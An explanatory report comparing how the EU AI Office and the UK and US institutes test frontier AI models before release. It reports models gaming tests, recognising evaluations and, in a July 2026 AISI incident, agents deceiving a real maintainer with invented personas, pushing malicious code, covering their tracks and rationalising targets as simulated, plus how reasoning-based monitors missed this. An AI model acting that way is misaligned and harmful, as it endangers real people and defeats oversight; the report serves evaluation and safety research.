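# Government testing of advanced AI models before release: the EU AI Office compared with the UK and US institutes

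## What is testing before release, and which public bodies do it?

Testing before release means examining a new AI model before customers or the public can use it. Governments take an interest because the most capable models at any given time, known as frontier models, have abilities that can affect public safety, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping with the biology and chemistry behind weapons. A model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, normally tests it first. Since late 2023, public bodies have also run tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department, now named CAISI, test models by agreement with the companies. The European Commission's AI Office works under a binding law, the EU's AI Act, but is still building the means to test.

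### From training to release

Developing a frontier model begins with a training run, in which the provider passes a very large body of text, code and other data through a neural network to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Further training gets the model to follow instructions, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse certain requests. This stage produces a series of versions, so outside testers do not always see the one that customers will get. In November 2025, for example, the AI Security Institute reported on tests of a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

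The next stage is internal use, when the provider's own staff work with the model before anyone else does. They use it to write code and run experiments, and increasingly let it act as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model can do damage at this stage without ever reaching a customer, so a test in the last weeks before launch comes too late to address that risk. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists weak controls on internal use, training and containment among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

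Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before launch, but the risk also depends on how a developer uses and governs the model inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, therefore proposes giving independent assessors continuous, employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of frontier companies have said they will host such assessments.

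Release takes two main forms. A hosted model's weights stay on computers that the provider controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, the provider publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run them privately and train them further. EU law calls release "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Some models are released only after a long time, or never. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 press release from the US standards agency that houses the American centre, mentions evaluations of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

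The value of testing a model before release depends largely on how it is released. Once the weights are public, the provider cannot recall them or correct copies on other people's machines, and users can retrain those copies to stop refusing harmful requests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore asks for stronger safeguards where release is irreversible. The provider of a hosted model can still add a filter, block an account or withdraw the model after launch. But misuse can start within minutes, and a later fix does not undo an attack. If a test before release gives a bad result, the provider can still change or delay the product, if it chooses to.

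Testing a model after release can still inform governments and prospective users, though it comes too late to keep published weights private. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the American centre then assessed it, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A model's abilities can also grow after launch, so the results of a test before release can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists several occasions for testing again: the provider connects the model to new tools, such as web search; the provider lets customers train it for a specialist field; or somebody outside the company finds a better way to run it as an agent or to get round its safeguards.

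### What the tests look for

An "evaluation" is any structured test of a model. The term covers at least three kinds that are easy to confuse: tests of capability, of safeguards, and of the model's conduct.

A capability test measures what a model can do. In early 2026, the AI Security Institute tested how far each of seven language models could get through a long sequence of attack steps in two purpose-built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where attacks cannot harm real systems. For shorter tasks, the institute grades difficulty by the human experience needed. The scale in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* runs from novice to expert, and expert tasks typically require ten or more years in the field.

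The tester here wants to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, because a determined attacker will look for it too. Getting a model to show its full ability, known as elicitation, involves supplying tools, trying different instructions and allowing more computing time. It may also involve removing safeguards, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. According to NIST, developers frequently give the American centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed for this reason.

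Safeguards are the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, chiefly trained refusals and input and output filters. Specialists test them by writing prompts intended to get past the refusals, looking mainly for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that works across many harmful requests. The test assesses how much effort a hostile user needs to get dangerous help from the product as sold. Anthropic and OpenAI had both institutes do this kind of testing on their systems in 2025, under voluntary arrangements that Whittaker summarises for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

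Tests of conduct examine what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. The tester gives the model ordinary work, usually as an agent, with some opportunity to misbehave, and records what it does. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published its method for checking whether recent frontier models would sabotage AI safety research they had been assigned. Researchers often classify such tests under "alignment", meaning how reliably a system behaves as its developers intended.

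The distinction matters because the results call for different responses. If a hosted model is very capable at hacking, its provider can strengthen the safeguards and may still have a reasonable case for release. The same result is much harder to address for an open-weight model because users can remove the safeguards, so the case for release depends mostly on the capability finding. Bad conduct is a problem even in a model that is never released to customers, because the provider's own staff may already be running it as an agent. Readers therefore learn little from a headline that a government "tested" a model unless they know which of these things it tested.

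### Provider, evaluator, institute, regulator

Who ran the test matters about as much as what they tested. Providers know their models best and have the fullest access to them, but they also have a commercial interest in the result, which depends a good deal on judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that a company has to decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that it has no obligation to disclose these as decisions. Two companies could each report that a model passed and mean quite different things.

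An external evaluator is a tester independent of the provider. It may be private, like the American non-profit METR, or public. Independence removes the most obvious conflict of interest and lets the evaluator decide which risks to look for, a freedom the AI Security Institute counts among the main benefits of outside testing. But the evaluator still depends on the provider, which usually decides which version of the model it sees, for how long and through what kind of access. The provider also may not invite an evaluator back after it publishes something unwelcome.

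A government institute such as AISI or CAISI is an external evaluator backed by a state. It can draw on secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do, which private testers generally cannot, and it can brief ministers directly. The British and American institutes cannot give orders to companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation leaves open whether the institute sees a new model before release, whether it hears about incidents, and what happens when its assessment differs from the company's. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from the British institute.

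Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had the power to require documents, evaluate models itself and seek corrective measures, according to Martino Lena. The Office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A regulator with these powers may still have too few people who know how to examine a model, and an institute with excellent testers may lack the legal authority to examine one without an invitation.

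In other industries, one agency often both tests products and sets the standards for them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of American road safety, where the federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the national standards. In AI, different bodies have mostly done these two jobs so far.

### Why a test is not a certificate

Testing before release can also be confused with conformity assessment, the formal check of a product against legal requirements. EU law has long used it for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The manufacturer or an authorised outside body carries out the check, and a product that passes may carry the CE mark and go on sale.

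The same procedure applies under the AI Act to "high-risk" AI systems, a category defined by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the examples of software that sorts job applicants' CVs and software that scores exams. Frontier models themselves fall under a separate set of duties for "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. Those duties include testing but not a conformity assessment. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-sorting tool on a frontier model, the conformity assessment applies to the tool.

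There is a scientific as well as a legal reason for caution. A certificate needs an agreed list of requirements and tests that reliably show whether a product meets them. In 2024 the AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe, and described its own results as a snapshot of capabilities and weaknesses. A provider's statement that a government institute examined its model before launch is evidence of scrutiny, but not of official approval, which neither institute issues.

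### The three bodies and their names

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the government decided to break up that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (July 2026) assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office. AISI does research and gives advice, and is not a regulator.

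**CAISSI.** The Biden administration created the American centre as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It too has an advisory role, and NIST describes its work with companies in terms of voluntary agreements and standards.

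A presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Official American documents now use "SI" for the same commercial systems that others call AI, so the centre's latest name does not indicate what it tests. In texts from 2023 to early 2025, "AISI" can mean either the British or the American institute.

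The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, and its name has not changed since. The Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not a separate agency. It is the only regulator among the three bodies and supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

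## What does a public body need to test an advanced model?

The AI Office, the British institute and the American centre have very different legal powers, but they need much the same things to run a competent test. These are access to the model, time, specialists, knowledge of real threats, fresh test tasks and somewhere to run them, a large computing budget, and people to read the model's output. When one of these is missing, the usual result is a false negative. The model fails the test, and the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the test was too weak to reveal it.

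### Access to the model

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies outside evaluators' access by how much of the model they can examine, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The most limited kind of model access is "black-box" access, where testers send prompts and read the answers. Testers who have only the public product face the same refusals and filters as any customer. Limits on the number of requests can also prevent testers from doing enough runs for a statistically sound result.

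The most useful addition is a version of the model without safeguards, often called "helpful-only". OpenAI has given cybersecurity and biosafety testers models both with and without safeguards. The deepest access xAI had given outsiders was to a helpful-only or untuned model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares companies' practices.

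Testing a model's safeguards requires the version with those safeguards in place, exactly as customers will get it. AISI lacked this version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Its specialists had found a universal jailbreak, which OpenAI said it had fixed, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

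Testers also want to see the model's reasoning. Current models write out their working, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or act. With the raw text, a tester can tell a refusal from a real failure and spot statements that the model seems to be in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which removing such statements raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

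Testers who read only a model's written reasoning can miss signs that it suspects a test. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken signs of this suspicion at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for suspicions the model wrote down. Apollo Research tests models for deception, so it has an interest in deeper access to them, but these figures come from Anthropic's own analysis.

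To look at a model's internal states, a tester needs "grey-box" or "white-box" access. With grey-box access, the tester can retrain the model on chosen data or see the probability it gives to each possible next word. Retraining can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, and the probabilities let the tester estimate performance well from fewer runs. With white-box access, the tester can also read and alter all the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works.

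The term "white-box access" does not yet have a settled meaning. Charnock and colleagues include access through a controlled interface, even if the weights stay on the company's servers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, define it as full access to the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. A company that offers "white-box access" could mean either. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence that these methods find more problems comes mostly from open-weight models.

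Companies have real reasons to limit access to their models. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, from theft of the model to accounts that stay open after the work ends. An evaluator could use next-word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and a helpful-only model would be a useful hacking tool for anyone who stole the password. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and separation of duties can handle most of these risks, and that grey-box access is "clearly within reach" today. A public body still has to secure its own staff, accounts and computers well enough to hold such material safely.

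The last kind of access is to documents that describe which dangerous topics the training data covered, what standing instructions the model receives, how the filters work, and how the company ran its own tests. Without them, testers may spend their few days repeating the company's work. They also can't tell whether the company reported only results with the safeguards on, which make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Companies may share little. In one case, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

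Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including a helpful-only version and raw reasoning; basic documents | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also retraining, next-word probabilities and a detailed account of the company's test methods | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also activations, full internal test reports and details of the training data | Models whose release depends on the result |

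They match these levels to the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under the code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the term is not defined. The researchers based the match on their own reading of the code, and they expect it to change as practice does.

### Time before release

Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. Testers have often had much less. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, AISI had three working days and the American centre had a one-week window. The longest documented period for a recent model was for GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before its August 2025 release and evaluated for three weeks. These testing times come from companies' and evaluators' own reports, collected in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment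 Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did much of the collecting, with spot checks by miclchen, and the list covers only tests whose length was disclosed.

With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, build special tools or repeat runs that broke. Apollo Research had access to early versions of Opus 4.6 for less than two weeks before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken too long to develop.

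A longer period causes delay, and the model may also change during those 20 days, leaving the tester with a careful result about a version that nobody will use. It is probably sensible to start early on a near-final version and then run a shorter check on the finished one. Where testing is voluntary, the tester may get neither version. Anthropic reportedly did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI before its launch in September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

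### Specialists, threats and test tasks

A public body needs machine-learning engineers to run a model and build the software around it, and biologists and chemists to judge whether its laboratory advice would work. The AI Security Institute gave its question sets to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Without these baselines, testers could not tell whether a model that scored 45% was weak or better than most experts. The institute's specialists also test whether models can write laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment went wrong, because knowing facts is a small part of laboratory skill.

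Expertise matters as much in tests of safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI's red team, the specialists who play the attacker, used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a tool for attacking GPT-5.5. The tool inserted a reusable bypass into the conversation and kept it there across turns. A team that only typed in clever prompts might have reported that the safeguards held.

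Testers can use knowledge of real threats, much of it secret, to decide what to test. An intelligence service may know which groups want a given weapon, how much money and skill they have, and where they get stuck. Testers can then concentrate on the step that holds real attackers back. Without this knowledge, they have to guess at the attacker when they choose tasks and set a budget. OpenAI recommends testing safeguards against the strongest credible attack within a defined budget. A budget that is too small makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, while one far beyond any real attacker's means overstates the danger. However, a public body can't publish tests based on secret knowledge, so others can't check them.

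The tasks should be new to the model. If the answers were in its training data, or if it can look them up during the test, a high score may overstate its ability. Public test sets are especially vulnerable to this problem, so a public body needs a private stock of tasks and has to keep replacing them. It also needs people to check the tasks, because a missing file or a wrong answer key can make a problem impossible to solve.

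Some abilities show up only in larger environments. AISI's short cyber tasks are "capture-the-flag" problems, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Its cyber range "The Last Ones" combines 32 steps into one attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A tester with only the short tasks could not see whether a model can keep track of a long operation and recover from its mistakes.

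In biology, the equivalent is a laboratory study in which volunteers attempt harmless versions of the relevant procedures with and without a model's help. Question sets can't show whether that help makes a difference in the laboratory. But recruiting volunteers and running experiments takes far longer than the time usually available before release, so a public body will normally have laboratory results only for older models and has to use quicker tests to judge how much the new one adds.

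### Elicitation and the computing budget

Elicitation depends heavily on the "harness", the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and handles errors. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task a good harness replaces the older part of the record with a summary, a technique called compaction. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges with compaction, so a tester whose harness lacked it would have underestimated the model.

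The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. A tester looking for the upper limit of a model's ability should use the strongest credible setup, while one comparing two models should usually give both the same setup, even if it suits neither perfectly. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex. This promotes the company's own product, but the reasoning is sound because many users will run the model that way.

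The tester must also decide how long the model may work. Evaluators usually set this limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. An agent rereads its earlier work at each step, so the count rises quickly. Until late 2025 a modest limit did little harm, since most models got stuck early and would not have made use of more tokens.

AISI and Irregular, a company that specialises in cybersecurity evaluations, found that this had changed and that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports tests in which each organisation ran some of its private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by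 roughly the same amount, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small for precise success rates, and the researchers could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the harness.

AISI then extended the work beyond cybersecurity in *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The researchers tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Every model used the same simple harness, with compaction, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Another AI model ended an attempt when three answers in a row were equivalent. The researchers ran each task five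 times telling the model whether its answers were right, and five times without telling it.

They compared the results at the usual published budget with those at a much larger one:

| Test set | Subject | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
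| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The software gains are smaller than the improvement of about 25% that AISI's July summary reports on the same two test sets, because that figure is for a rise from 1 to 10 million tokens. The table starts from the top of the usual range, where evaluators already allow several million tokens and most of the improvement has already happened.

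The study also drew on separate cyber data, in which ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens each. All ten were still improving at the limit. Five models tried The Last Ones, a cyber range, with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at that limit, while the weakest had stalled early and the strongest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high score. AISI reports that no model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

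AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to matter most for safety.

The token budget affects a widely used measure called the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon at 80% reliability was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A forecast based on the smaller budget would therefore have been too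 late in predicting when models would reach some dangerous level.

More tokens do not always help. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research non-profit MIRI, reports diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for models from every period it examined. This is compatible with AISI's results, since a fixed gain per doubling means that each extra token adds less. Nobody knows in advance where the plateau lies. On HealthBench every model reached it within the usual 16,000 tokens, while in the capture-the-flag tasks it lay beyond 50 million. AISI is now trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks as the token limit rises.

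Results also depend on how the tester uses the tokens. On HealthBench, making a single attempt longer had almost no effect, but splitting the same total among ten separate attempts raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9 when it was not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but less so for open-ended advice that nobody can check quickly.

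### What it costs to rule something out

A tester may want to show that a model almost never succeeds at a dangerous task. Suppose it makes *n* independent attempts and fails them all. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a success rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 attempts with no successes.

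AISI ran five attempts per task in each part of its study, and five failures rule out very little. The approximation is too rough for so few attempts, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the model's success rate. AISI's design works well for tracing how average scores change with the budget. It was not meant to show that a model can't do a particular task.

For the cost, take Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* prices at $8 per million tokens of input, $40 per million of output, and $0.20 per million for rereading stored text. Assume that each attempt uses 5 million tokens: 4.5 million reread, 0.4 million of new input and 0.1 million of output. Leaving aside any charge for storing the text, the sums are:

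| | 5 million tokens per attempt | 50 million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | $0.90 | $9 |
| New input | $3.20 | $32 |
| Output | $4.00 | $40 |
| One attempt | $8.10 | $81 |
| 300 attempts at one task | $2,430 | $24,300 |
| 300 attempts at each of 71 tasks | about $173,000 | about $1.7 million |

The estimate depends heavily on the mix of tokens, which is a guess. Without the discount for rereading, an attempt at the smaller budget would cost $43.20, more than five times as much. As a check on the larger budget, AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Those runs used older models, and a run that succeeds early costs less than one that uses its whole budget without succeeding. One attempt is still cheap for a government, but repeating it across many tasks, several models and different harnesses is expensive.

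The bound holds only for the task, model version, harness and budget tested. In AISI's March experiment, models solved some tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, so 300 failures at 5 million would not have ruled out success with a larger budget. Better elicitation could also turn failure into success. The attempts may also share a fault, such as a broken tool, in which case 300 failures provide no more evidence than one. If the 300 attempts are spread over many tasks, they limit only the average success rate, and the rate on one task could be much higher.

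A 1% success rate may still be too high, because an attacker who can see which attempts worked can keep trying until one does. At $81 per attempt, one success costs about $8,100, which many criminal groups could afford. Irregular proposes reporting this "cost per success", the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is often easier to compare with a real attacker's budget than a percentage is.

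### Inspect, optstop and reading the records

A new testing body can use existing software for some of its work. AISI, the British institute, released Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, as open source in April 2024. The tester supplies the tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a scoring rule. Inspect then runs the model, gives it tools and records what it does. AISI later added ready-made tests and a toolkit for running agents in isolated environments. METR, which does some of the best-known testing outside government, has moved its own tests to Inspect. Inspect does not provide the private tasks, specialists or access to unreleased models that a testing body also needs.

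Evaluators usually repeat every task the same number of times, even if the answer is clear after a few runs. AISI's *Early Stopping* describes how Inspect can skip further repeats once earlier results make them unnecessary. AISI's tool optstop determines when to stop. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool keeps a running estimate of the model's performance and the uncertainty around it, for both single tasks and groups of tasks. It stops sampling when the range of uncertainty is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise the evaluation runs to its planned end.

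*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch) tested the method in nine settings, covering three types of score and three levels of performance. In a typical design of 200 tasks with ten repeats each, or 2,000 runs, optstop cut 57% to 97% of the runs without changing the overall conclusions. The savings would be smaller for a plan with fewer repeats. The published tests used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, where a run is a single short answer, so they don't show how much a tester would save on long agent tasks.

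The optstop tool probably helps little with the 300-failure problem. The purpose of a safety test may be to detect a rare success, so the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. Its main use would be to save money on tasks that a model can clearly do, which the tester can then spend on tasks where the model's ability is in doubt.

Finally, a public body needs people to review what the model did. The example above involves 300 attempts, and an attempt with 50 million tokens includes a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words. No staff could read all of that. The AI Security Institute has released two tools to help. Inspect Scout analyses records in bulk, and Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work and pick out the parts to examine closely.

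People still have to make the judgement, and it can change the result a great deal. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited flaws in the tests to earn some of its successes, and discounting those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Reviewers can also raise an estimate when they find that a run the computer scored as a failure ended in a refusal or a crashed tool.

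## Can a government test dangerous models safely and trust the results?

A realistic test of hacking ability gives a model good tools, plenty of time and few restrictions, so the tester has to keep the model from doing damage outside the test. The tester also has to work out what the score means, because models sometimes cheat or recognise that they are in a test. AISI met both problems in July 2026. On 21 July it published evidence that every model it had checked for cheating had tried it. A week later it discovered that agents in one of its tests had been acting against real people.

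### AISI's incident of July 2026

According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in AISI's tests. But in April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. In another test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure.

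The July evaluation compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 runs in total, each looking for a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff checked the agent's record and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says that staff had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

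The response to the alert was quick, but the conduct had begun on Saturday 25 July, and general security monitoring did not catch it until the Tuesday. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The institute describes the setting as "a controlled evaluation", which overstates the control in a test with open internet access and no live supervision.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, about one in five. Most came from one long effort in which the agent tried to get malicious code into the open-source project, invented several people to press the maintainer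 into accepting it, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it in public. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same task, which later agents found and used.

The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment built for such material. AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

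AISI had supplied the internet connection, so no agent broke out of its sandbox. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs it had also misconfigured the instructions, which made a solvable task appear impossible within the agent's limits. That error can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

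Organisations other than AISI have had this problem too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists incidents in tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and The Indian Express reported another at Google in September.

AISI disclosed the incident a week after finding it. It named the models, notified GitHub and the other parties affected, and began arranging an independent review by METR. It also began searching past transcripts for cases it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

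AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. About two months later, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its testing after making three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Staff must now justify internet access, which they once granted by default. The institute added real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an evaluation's scope. It now designs evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit.

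### Why Mythos 5 attacked real people

Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI's 23 October analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether this was an honest mistake, in which case clearer information should have stopped the model.

The researchers returned to the point in the original run where the agent was about to submit the malicious code. They expanded the compacted summary of its earlier work with up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second AI model made up the replies from websites and tools, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, the researchers stopped the task and asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of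 the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. An operator would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where a model might give it more weight.

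Mythos 5's reasons for treating people as simulated were often poor. For example, it often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion should sometimes produce errors in the other direction, so this pattern supports their hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task.

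Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis in September after studying other incidents, in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about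 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

This matters for containment because many monitors work by reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that its offline monitors of this kind would have missed its Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the incident as having no real stakes. Its live blocking monitors, however, reliably caught such behaviour.

### What a new testing body would need

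A public body that wants to test dangerous models should build and test its containment before it asks for access to them. The Australian government's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, giving it few permissions and short-lived passwords, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

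AISI's experience suggests that someone with authority to stop long test runs has to be on call, or software has to do it, because the runs continue over weekends. It also suggests that staff should check that a task's intended solution works before a model spends hours looking for another one, and that the testing body needs a plan for telling outsiders what its agents have done to them.

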